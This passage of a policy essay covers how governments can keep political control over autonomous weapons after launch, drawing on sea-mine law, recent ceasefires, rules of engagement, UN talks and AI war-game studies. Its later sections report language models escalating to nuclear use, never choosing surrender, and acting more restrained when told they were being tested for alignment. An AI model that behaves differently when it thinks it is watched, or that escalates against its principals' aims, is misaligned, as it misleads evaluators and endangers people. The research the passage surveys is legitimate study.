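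Real policy changes cluster during talks between leaders, so the risk of acting on outdated orders is highest near the end of a war, when an attack can do the most political harm. The admiral in the strait could have reduced that risk by sending the drones out for two hours at a time once talks began, but only if someone had told the admiral about the talks.

### The precedent of sea mines

Sea mines were the first weapons governments faced that stayed dangerous after the orders to use them had lapsed. Russia and Japan laid thousands of mines during their war of 1904–05, and many broke loose. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegates reported that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, mostly in fishing and trading boats, and that some of the deaths came after the war.

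The conference responded with its Convention VIII on submarine contact mines. A drifting mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks free, and a torpedo once it has missed its target. In each case, the weapon's own mechanism must make it safe after control is lost, even if no message can reach it and no one acts.

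The precedent is weaker for a weapon that stays where its owners put it. Under the convention, an anchored mine that holds its position can remain deadly for years, because governments need only do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger areas as soon as military needs allow, and after the war they must remove their own mines. A submersible patrolling out of contact is closer to this case than to the drifting mine. The convention covers only mines that explode on contact, so it would not have applied to CAPTOR either. Its rules bind governments only in wars where every belligerent has joined the convention, and Russia never did.

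Mines also show how hard it is to establish afterwards whose weapon did what. In March 2022 sea mines drifted to the Turkish and Romanian coasts, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. The announcement rule is still useful, because a government that cannot recall its weapons can at least tell the other side where they are.

### Ceasefires in 2025 and 2026

Recent wars have produced many drone attacks after a ceasefire was supposed to begin. Russia and Ukraine accused each other of hundreds during a 30-hour Easter truce in April 2025. On 19 June 2026, the day a ceasefire took effect at 4 p.m., an Israeli drone killed two people on a motorcycle in southern Lebanon (Xinhua, *2 killed in Israeli drone strike in S. Lebanon despite ceasefire*, 2026). *Israel prepares response over Hezbollah drone strike* (Ben Kimon, Kraus and Yehoshua, 2026) describes how Israel looked for a way the following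 month to respond to an attack by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah without causing the ceasefire to collapse. In November, Israeli drone strikes killed two Palestinians in Gaza, where a ceasefire was also in force (The Express Tribune, *Israeli drone strikes kill 2 Palestinians in Gaza despite ceasefire*, 2026).

None of these reports mentions a weapon that chose its own target. *Hezbollah violated ceasefire with FPV drone strike on IDF force, military confirms* (Yehoshua, 2026) describes an August 2026 attack in which Hezbollah used a drone that a pilot steers through its camera. News reports seldom explain how a drone found its target, so a few autonomous attacks could have gone unnoticed. Still, the known cases look like decisions by people who knew about the ceasefire and attacked anyway. They also suggest that one late attack need not end a truce, since Israel and Hezbollah both judged,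 at least for a time, that keeping the agreement mattered more than retaliating.

Leaders who wanted their forces to stop could usually reach them. On 24 June 2025, hours after President Trump announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran, Israeli jets took off in response to missiles that Israel said Iran had fired after the deadline. Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home and telephoned the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Israel later said that its aircraft had hit one radar site and that it had called off further attacks. An autonomous drone without a radio link could not have received a recall order and would have continued to its target.

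In October 2026, Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Refinery Strikes Pause After Trump Ceasefire Announcement* (2026) reports that Russia said it had intercepted 151 Ukrainian drones that night, but there were no reports of new strikes on refineries. Zelensky said his forces had received the necessary orders. If people choose each long-range drone's destination shortly before launch, a new order can take effect the same evening. The Kremlin had not confirmed any terms, and a Ukrainian official said Russia hit a power plant in Kharkiv after the announcement.

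Leys's switch has only two positions, so it could not have implemented this ceasefire. The war continued and most targets were still allowed, but one category was not. A recall system would need at least enough capacity to specify the prohibited category.

The closest recent parallel to his problem involved human forces. On 1 March 2026, with Iran under attack, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, answered questions about Iranian strikes on Oman, which had served as an intermediary in nuclear talks with the United States. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) reports him saying that the strikes were "not our choice" and that isolated units were acting on general instructions given in advance. Iran had spread command across many separate units so that they could keep fighting without central command, a doctrine that Gulf News calls "mosaic defence". His statement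 may have been partly an excuse, since a government that regrets an attack benefits from disowning it. If it was true, forces designed to keep fighting after losing their headquarters had attacked a country that could have helped to end the war.

### Whether machines make peace harder to reach

Outdated orders threaten a peace that leaders have already agreed to. Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus Ad Bellum Proportionality*, argues that fighting with autonomous weapons makes leaders less likely to agree to peace at all. She starts from the just war principle that a state may go to war only if the good it can expect to achieve outweighs the harm. This comparison includes every foreseeable harm, but only the good that belongs to the just cause, such as defending territory.

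Roff takes the case most favourable to autonomous weapons, in which a state under unjust attack defends itself with machines alone and loses no soldiers. This defence seems clearly proportionate if judged on a single round of fighting. But each round affects the next, so she counts the benefits and harms across all rounds and requires that the benefits at least equal the harms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defence by machines brings 10 units of good in the first round and only 4 of harm, because no soldiers die. The enemy is so embittered that the next round brings 2 of good and 9 of harm. The total is 6 − 7 = −1, so the war fails the test. Defence by soldiers might do more harm at first, with 10 of good and 7 of harm, but lead to a shorter second round with 2 of good and 3 of harm. The total would then be 3 − 1 = 2.

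Roff's argument depends on the bitterness that she thinks machine armies cause. A state that sends one, she says, tells the enemy's people that they are not worth the risk of sending human beings to fight them. She points to reports that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia helped extremist groups to recruit. Where hatred and distrust are high, she argues, wars become contests that end only in surrender or destruction. She also expects an arms race, which would add to the harm. She concludes that even a state with a just cause must be willing to risk its soldiers' lives instead of relying on machines alone.

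Phillips (2021) replies in *The Automation of Authority* that any advantage in numbers, position or technology breeds resentment, and that many modern wars are already so unequal that autonomous weapons might add little. He also holds that justice does not require the side in the right to appease the side in the wrong. His first point is strong, because people in Pakistan had reason to resent the killings themselves, and strikes by crewed bombers might have angered them as much. To support Roff, researchers would have to compare attacks that did the same damage with and without a human attacker. His second point does not address her concern, because a state that cannot win outright needs the other side's agreement to end the war, even if that side is in the wrong.

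Roff's evidence also gives more hope of settlement in wars between states than her conclusion suggests. She cites a count in which 67 of 104 such wars between 1816 and 1991 ended in negotiation, but relies on the much worse record of civil wars because she expects machines to create the kind of hatred seen in those wars. She calls her arguments conjectural.

Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, object to the calculation itself because nobody has a reliable rule for working out how one war affects the length or severity of the next. They are responding to the related claim that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent. Their objection also applies to Roff's later rounds, though less strongly, because the next month of a war is easier to foresee than the next war. The claim that autonomous weapons will make wars less harmful overall depends on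 the same forecast, so the objection applies to it too. Roff gives a reason to expect that resentment will make peace harder, but no way to tell whether that harm will outweigh the lives saved.

A government's inability to stop its weapons is a firmer reason to expect trouble because it does not depend on how anyone feels about being attacked by a machine. If the neighbour in the strait doubts that the ministers can call off their drones, it has a practical reason to keep its own boats armed and at sea during the talks. The ministers could reassure it by announcing where the drones are and when their fuel will run out, as the mine convention's rule on danger areas suggests, but that would give an enemy useful information before they knew whether the peace would hold.

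## Political limits set before launch

A government that may lose contact with a weapon has to decide before launch what the weapon must not do. On one view, good decisions at that stage are enough, and the drone itself need not respond to political reasons. The ministries, headquarters and planning staffs around it do that, and the drone only carries out the last step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory is compatible with this view, since they ask whether the whole system tracks human reasons.

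### Control spread through an organisation

Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, makes the case with an example that involves no autonomous weapon in *Autonomous weapons*, an essay on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An F-16 pilot bombs a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night with JDAMs, satellite-guided bombs that steer themselves to set coordinates. Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, a recommended mix of weapons, the aim points and a weather forecast. Staff at headquarters have already checked that the compound is a lawful target. The pilot flies within range and releases the bombs when the aircraft's computer suggests. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and makes no legal assessment.

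It is doubtful whether the pilot controls the bombs, but Ekelhof thinks the better question is whether the armed forces as an organisation control their critical decisions about targets. Many people share that control, including those who set the objectives, approve the targets, estimate the harm to civilians and decide on restrictions. Most of them finish their work before the aircraft takes off.

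Her account also describes political control well for a raid like this. Ministers can rule out a compound or insist on approving it themselves, and the pilot need not know why. The target is a building, which cannot withdraw, and the bombs land about a minute after release, so there is little time for anyone's reasons to change.

A hunting drone can attack long after launch. Ekelhof distinguishes deliberate targeting, in which staff plan an attack on a known target, from dynamic targeting, in which forces attack targets that turn up during the mission. A drone that searches for speedboats for four days is doing dynamic targeting. When a pilot does this, people on the ground describe each target over the radio and can take that day's guidance into account. Staff who launch a drone without a radio link approve only a class of target, an area and a period.

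A later proposal in the philosophy of technology combines Ekelhof's account with the tracking and tracing conditions by treating them as two levels of control. At the operational level, planners constrain the weapon through briefings, approved targets and rules. At the design level, engineers treat tracking and tracing as technical requirements. On this view, "full autonomy" is no special cause for fear, because a weapon that selects its own targets still does so within limits that planners and engineers have set. Looking at both levels together helps to find faults between them. In the convoy case, for example, engineers might have given the patrol boats an option to spare any craft heading away, while the admiral's staff never learned of it. But planners and engineers both set their limits before launch, and neither level includes the ministers.

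An organisation can also fail to track a reason even when its members know every relevant fact between them. When the patrol boats sank the enemy boat, the leaders knew about the agreement and the admiral knew about the five-mile line, but nobody knew both. Ekelhof is right that the organisation does the tracking, but it can do so only if whoever learns of a change can find, in time, the person able to alter or stop the weapon.

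Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes networked systems in which one sensor spots a target, a program elsewhere checks it and a third machine attacks, with the roles changing according to circumstances. It may be impossible to say in advance which combination will make up the weapon. A minister who restricts one type of drone may therefore leave another type able to attack using the same data.

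### Orders written in advance

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, in *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* (2023), proposes a way to command machines that act too fast, too slowly or in numbers too large for people to follow. She bases it on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would record what an autonomous system may do, and the people accountable would settle its terms before deployment, when they had time to think.

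Commanders would prepare by working with the system in trials and simulations. Engineers would slow these down for a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, so that commanders could go through each decision, and speed them up for a long undersea patrol. For a swarm, engineers would run many simulated missions and show commanders how much the results varied. Devitt does not specify which limits a directive should contain, leaving them to be worked out for each weapon.

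Rehearsals like these could reveal exceptions that a written order misses. For example, a minister who watched a month of simulated convoys in an hour might well ask how the weapon would treat a boat that is heading home.

The medical comparison is weaker on authority. A patient's old instructions govern her treatment because she can no longer give new ones. The ministers in the strait could still decide, and had decided that the boats should go home, but they had no way to tell the weapons. The old directive therefore should not have overridden their new decision. Care directives also seldom stand alone, because doctors and relatives interpret them when they do not fit the case, and many countries let patients name someone to decide for them. Nobody can do this for a weapon that is out of contact, so its directive needs at least an expiry time, like the auto-off timer that Leys proposes.

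### The *Stark* and the *Vincennes*

Governments have far more experience with rules of engagement. In "Rules of Engagement" (1991), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that these rules can fail in two ways. If they are too loose, forces may start a fight that their leaders wanted to avoid. If they are too tight, forces may be unable to defend themselves or carry out their mission, and leaders may face a humiliating loss that pushes them towards a larger war. Two American warships sent to the Persian Gulf because of the Iran-Iraq War made these errors, one each, within 14 months.

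On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The crew had followed the jet on radar and called it by radio, but never fired a weapon. Their rules allowed the captain to act against an aircraft that showed hostile intent, without waiting for it to fire first, so the Navy's investigators blamed him and his officers rather than the rules. The crew did not expect an attack because Iraq was not an American enemy and its aircraft often flew past on their way to attack Iranian shipping. The ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby, though the ship's structure might have blocked its aim even if it had been switched on.

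The Pentagon then revised the rules for the Gulf, stressing that captains should protect their ships and need not wait for an attacker to fire. On 3 July 1988 Captain Will Rogers of the cruiser *Vincennes* had about four minutes to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft that was not answering his radio warnings. He shot it down. It was Iran Air Flight 655. Misread radar data contributed to his decision, as did the memory of the recent attack on the *Stark*. Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate *Sides*, who was under the same rules and watching the same aircraft, had concluded that it was no threat.

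In 1988, the rules of engagement left both ships' captains room for judgement, and they used it differently. With an autonomous weapon, somebody has to choose in advance how much evidence of a threat the weapon needs before it attacks.

Suppose software gives every boat that crosses the five-mile line a threat score, and the weapon fires at any boat whose score is above a threshold. Harmless boats' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and attackers' scores follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Because the curves overlap, no threshold avoids both firing on harmless boats and missing attackers.

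| Threshold | Harmless boats attacked | Attackers let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% |

Raising the threshold spares more harmless boats but lets more attackers through. An incident like the *Vincennes* shootdown creates pressure to raise it, and one like the attack on the *Stark* creates pressure to lower it. Neither change helps the software tell the two kinds of boat apart, which only better information can do. If attackers scored 4 on average, a threshold of 2 would misjudge only about 2 per cent of each kind.

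The best threshold also depends on how bad the government considers each error and how many of the boats are attackers, neither of which the sensors measure. With these curves, an attacker is *e*^(2*x* − 2) times as likely as a harmless boat to score *x*. If both errors are equally bad, the weapon should fire when this ratio exceeds the number of harmless boats per attacker.

Suppose that on Monday half the armed boats crossing the line are attackers and half are harmless. The required ratio is 1, and the best threshold is 1. On Wednesday the leaders make their agreement, and 99 of every 100 boats are now going home. The required ratio rises to 99, and the best threshold rises to 1 + (ln 99)/2, or about 3.3. The boats look the same as on Monday, and the sensors work as well as before. Patrol boats still set at 1 would sink about 16 of every 99 boats going home.

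### What each kind of limit can carry

Armed forces have other tools for putting political limits into force before launch. Each suits some political reasons and fails with others.

| Limit | A reason it can carry | A reason it cannot carry |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Do not fire first | This boat technically breaks the rule but means no harm |
| Authority reserved to ministers | Whatever ministers think on the day | Any reason at all, if the weapon cannot reach them |
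| No-strike list | Never hit the ally's embassy | A place matters, but nobody has listed it |
| Geographic limit | Stay off the neighbour's mainland | Boats inside the area are now retreating |
| Time limit | Reconsider the operation every two hours | Leaders change their minds after one hour |
| Cap on engagements | Keep the first day's losses small | One bomber matters more than ten speedboats |
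| Circuit breaker | Do not let an exchange run on before ministers hear of it | This attack is real and the convoy needs defending |

A no-strike list can put a subtle political reason into effect if a person has worked it out beforehand. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, removed Kyoto from the list of targets for the atomic bomb. One of his reasons was that destroying the old capital would embitter the Japanese and might push them towards the Soviet Union after the war. No sensor could have detected that, but any bomber crew could comply once Stimson had turned it into a rule against bombing a named city.

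The list also has to be correct. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped JDAMs on a building in Belgrade that the CIA had identified as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the strike killed three Chinese journalists. The embassy had moved a few years before, but the databases that American planners used to avoid such sites still showed its old address. As in Ekelhof's example, many people shared control, and they missed the error because each office relied on the checks of the one before.

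Reserved authority is the most responsive tool, because ministers can take account of an agreement they made that morning. Ekelhof notes that commanders place the authority to attack at a higher or lower level depending on the risk to civilians, and governments can do the same with political risk. In the strait, the rules require the minister's approval for any strike on land. A drone with no radio link cannot ask for approval, so it can never strike on land under this rule. That is acceptable for a target that can wait, such as a port, but not for a launcher that is firing at merchant ships.

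A cap on engagements is easy to get wrong when weapons cannot communicate with each other. If the ministers want no more than six sinkings before they review the operation, programming 12 drones to stop at six will not work, because each drone counts only its own sinkings. The admiral has to send six drones that can each attack once. The neighbour could also use up the cap with decoys and send the real attackers afterwards.

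Military circuit breakers have to work without a central authority like the exchange that halted trading in the Flash Crash. One navy can still end a chain of automatic replies by itself if the other side's machines are only replying. Suppose each reply is 1.1 times as large as the attack before it, and the patrol boats have orders to stop after two replies and then defend themselves only against incoming missiles. The neighbour's boats fire first, with force 1. The patrol boats answer with 1.1, receive 1.21, answer with 1.33 and receive 1.46. They don't answer that last attack, so the neighbour's boats have nothing more to reply to. The two sides have together used about six times the force of the first attack, compared with 330 times if the firing had continued for three minutes.

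If the neighbour's boats are carrying out a planned assault, they will keep firing when the patrol boats stop, and the convoy will suffer. The admiral therefore faces Sagan's two errors again. A breaker is less dangerous on boats that have strong defences or nothing behind them to protect, so those boats should have the most sensitive breakers.

### The American directive

The 2023 revision of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 includes several of these limits. Engineers must test an autonomous weapon against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operators intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials, including the under secretary for policy, must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed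 forces field them.

The directive requires designers to make weapons robust enough to limit the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which would reduce accidental escalation. But it defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and commander's intent allow. The sinkings in the strait hit intended targets and stayed within all of these limits, so the directive does not count them as unintended engagements.

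The senior review could cover escalation, since that is part of the policy under secretary's job. But the review is of a type of weapon, often years before a crisis. A reviewer could ask whether a radar-hunting drone ignores early-warning radars, but could not ask about an agreement that nobody has made yet.

### The talks in Geneva

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by UN experts dated 18 December, lists limits that are almost the same as those in the table. States should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. The weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without a human. People must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must destroy or disable itself. The *Rolling text* ties these measures to the law of war and the protection of civilians, and does not mention escalation.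 A government could still use them for political ends. For example, a limit on duration meant to protect civilians also reduces the chance that a drone fights on after a ceasefire.

Rules that protect civilians do not always control escalation. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. An object that is military only because of how someone is using it, such as a bus carrying soldiers, may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. These rules would protect civilians, but they could still allow escalatory strikes on Russia's early-warning radar at Armavir, its strategic bombers, or the neighbour's armed speedboats on their way home, because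 all of these are military by nature.

The report the experts adopted on 4 September is weaker than the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability and reliability. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the two countries also forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI.

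The most important cut for escalation, which Human Rights Watch mentions in passing, narrowed the text from all international law to the law of war alone. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025, had affirmed that the UN Charter also applies to autonomous weapons. The Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, so it is the body of law closest to the political purpose of an operation. In its 2023 resolution on the subject, the Assembly had expressed concern that these weapons might lower the threshold for conflict.

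Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair distinguished between a particular formation picked out by the people planning an attack and a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects. Only a weapon that selects within a class counts as autonomous under the text. Drones sent against one flotilla would therefore fall outside the definition, while drones sent to sink any armed speedboat would fall inside it. The distinction helps political control because ministers can consider whether attacking that flotilla is wise, but it does not help if the flotilla turns for home after the drones have left.

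At the same meeting, Turkey put on record its view that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond the existing law of war, and that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a person has authorised in advance. Under that interpretation, the drones in the strait would raise no difficulty because they kept within their parameters.

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that states start negotiating rules. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text under which they would "negotiate"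 an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to including prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. ABC News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement while admitting that the glass might be half empty.

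Even if the campaigners had won a better result, it would have done little about escalation directly. The rival drafts that Løvold describes would have clarified or codified the law of war, adding new rules only where necessary. A treaty with firm limits on time and area would have helped indirectly, and governments can still adopt such limits on their own.

### Agreements between rivals

Governments have dealt with escalation more directly in talks about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement concerns escalation rather than the law of war, but it is a political statement with no means of verification, and it covers only the final decision. A conventional drone that blinded an early-warning radar could bring leaders to that decision without breaching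 the statement.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a broader measure, an international autonomous incidents agreement, in a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. It would follow the model of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after their navies had been dangerously harassing each other's ships. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at each other, to use set signals when manoeuvring close together, and to meet every year to discuss incidents. The new agreement would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces and give governments a way to clarify what happened after an encounter.

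Such an agreement would deal almost entirely with escalation. Engineers test their weapons against a guess at the enemy's software, and an agreement could improve that guess because each side would know some of the rules the other's machines follow. For instance, two navies might agree that their uncrewed boats will pause for five minutes after any exchange of fire. Each could then stop without giving the other an advantage, as long as both believed the other's boats would pause.

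Rivals could also agree on a signal that means a boat is withdrawing, such as a coded radio message that the other side's weapons recognise. This would turn a political fact into something a sensor can detect. An enemy might abuse the signal to get within range, although the law of war already forbids killing by pretending to surrender. Governments at war may also not trust each other enough to agree on a signal. In the convoy case, broadcasting it would also have revealed the agreement that the leaders were keeping secret.

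## Machines that interpret political purpose

Limits set before launch cannot include what leaders decide afterwards. The other remedy is a weapon that interprets the political situation and adjusts to it. An autonomous patrol boat of this kind would detect a column of boats heading home with covered launchers, take into account that its government wants to keep the neighbour's ally out of the war, and hold fire, although nobody had told it about an agreement. No publicly known weapon in service does this. But language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can discuss a government's aims in detail, and armed forces have begun to use them for planning and advice.

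### What the software receives

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to find targets in surveillance data automatically. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, it used convolutional neural networks, which learn from examples to classify images. On a drone, this kind of software receives camera images and returns a label with a degree of confidence, such as "armed speedboat, 94 per cent". The drone's navigation software receives positions, maps and obstacles. Neither program has an input for political information such as a peace offer, so even with better cameras, the drone would respond to it only if a person turned it into a setting.

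A language model receives text, so people can give it political reasons directly. It learns from histories, news reports and works of strategy during training, and users can add documents such as the ministers' instructions or the morning's intelligence summary. Such models mostly do staff work. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University, for instance, used one from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. A small language model could also run on a drone's computer, but when the drone was out of contact, the model would have only what people had entered before launch and what the sensors reported. It would have no record of a secret agreement and at best could infer one, as a human captain might, from boats behaving in ways that make no sense for attackers.

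### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) draws a distinction that helps describe what such a machine could take over. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether it will rain. Judgment determines how much the possible outcomes matter, such as whether getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella. In the strait, "this boat is probably going home" is a prediction, while "sinking a boat that is going home would be worse than letting one attacker through" is a judgment. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. War often lacks both, so Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armed forces that rely more on AI will need people more.

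Models of late 2026 make this distinction harder to maintain. If someone asks one whether to ram a ferry to keep a convoy on time, it will say no and explain why, using the kind of background knowledge that a commander's statement of intent leaves out. An article on CSIS's nuclear policy site predicts that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will blur as machines produce the analysis that commanders use to make decisions. *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, said in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war.

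A designer can also replace judgment with prediction by having a model estimate what the ministers would decide if asked. This is the most promising version of the remedy, because the weapon would then act on the ministers' values. It works for the ferry, since almost any minister would give the same answer. It works less well for new and disputed questions. Ministers make few decisions about war and peace, so a model has little data for predicting the next one. When reasons leave a choice open, as they did in the convoy case before the leaders' agreement, there is no answer until someone commits to one. A model might correctly estimate a 60 per cent chance that ministers would agree, but they would not yet have agreed.

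### Petrov's alarm

Stanislav Petrov used both abilities in September 1983 when he reported a Soviet missile warning as a malfunction. The small number of missiles made him doubt the warning, but the political context made an attack more plausible. Relations with Washington were very bad, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

A calculation with made-up figures shows how these considerations combine. Suppose the system gave a false alarm one night in 1,000, and the chance of an American attack on any night was one in 10,000. An alarm would then be ten times as likely to be false as real. Suppose also that a quarter of false alarms showed only a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in 1,000 would begin that way. The odds that an alarm showing a handful of missiles was false would be 10 × 250, or 2,500 to one. If the tension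 made an attack ten times as likely, the odds would still be 250 to one.

All of this is prediction, and a language model could do it, partly because Petrov's story is in the text it learned from. Petrov exercised judgment when he acted on his doubt, though he later said he had been far from certain. He had to weigh the risk of dismissing a real attack against the risk of passing a false warning to leaders who might retaliate, and his instructions were to pass warnings on.

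Besides the overconfidence that new technology invites, an AI warning system would have a weakness in its training data. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, developers would have to train it on simulated attacks because there is no large record of real ones.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

In RAND's 2020 war game, people decided how much freedom to give their machines, but since 2024 researchers have had language models play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five models as the decision-makers of rival nations, while another model described the consequences of their actions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude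 2, are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer ones.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed considerably when the scenario changed. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to how the models played them.

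In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced a move and privately chose their actual move, which could be different, from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Battlefield nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice only because a random accident built into the game made GPT-5.2's move more extreme than the one it had chosen. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

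Eight of the 30 options involved conceding or surrendering, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. A patrol boat that relied on such a model would be poorly suited to recognising that its leaders had let the enemy go home.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline it was restrained, its opponents took advantage, and it lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the time. An official who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it safe. Payne suspects that training on human raters' preferences gave the model a high threshold for using force, which a deadline could push it over, though outsiders cannot confirm this.

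### Responding to the right reasons

Under the tracking condition, a system's answer should change when, and only when, a relevant reason changes. Testing for this seems more useful than testing whether models are warlike, and several studies from 2026 make this test possible.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order a war to change another government's policy. The study varied the chance of success, domestic support, casualties and economic cost. In half the runs, it also added one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

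*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, changing the country the model advised and asking each question five times. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used an invented game in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them always wins. The result below comes from a version in which the model's side was already winning, so it had no need to launch.

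| What changed | Should the answer change? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, domestic support or casualties (Chupilkin) | Yes | Willingness rose with success and support, and fell with casualties |
| Nothing, because researchers repeated the question (Jensen and colleagues) | No | Models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of escalation questions |
| The language in which the model had to reason (Touchent) | No | Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 37% in Japanese |
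| One sentence saying that this was a test (Chupilkin) | No | Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 |
| The country that the model advised (Jensen and colleagues) | Sometimes | Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States |

The first row shows an advance, because these models respond to domestic support for a war, a political reason that no fielded weapon is known to respond to. Some of the difference between countries may also be appropriate, since their nuclear policies differ. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues checked, a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

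The other rows show models responding to things unrelated to what a government wants. For 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Without Chupilkin's extra sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect in 12. A ministry that tested a model before buying it could therefore approve one set of priorities and get another in service. Some models were consistent, but in a way no government should want. In Touchent's game, five of the nine launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

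### The critics of AI war games

Critics argue that games between models reveal little about real crises. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) blames the training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin and colleagues, 2026) objects that in open-ended games a model's words determine both what a player attempts and what happens next in the simulated world. It considers such games useful for finding faults in models, but says nobody should base plans or policy on them without a safety case that others can audit. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemate was more common than victory.

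League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI models in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then gave that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson suggest that the objective, rather than the model's disposition, may cause the escalation, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell the two explanations apart.

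The critics are right that these games cannot show how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Payne's game had no human players to compare with the models, and neither did the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students who had played four crisis simulations in their courses. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Players had three to six options for each decision, so random choices would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round. The models did not necessarily choose badly, because a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first.

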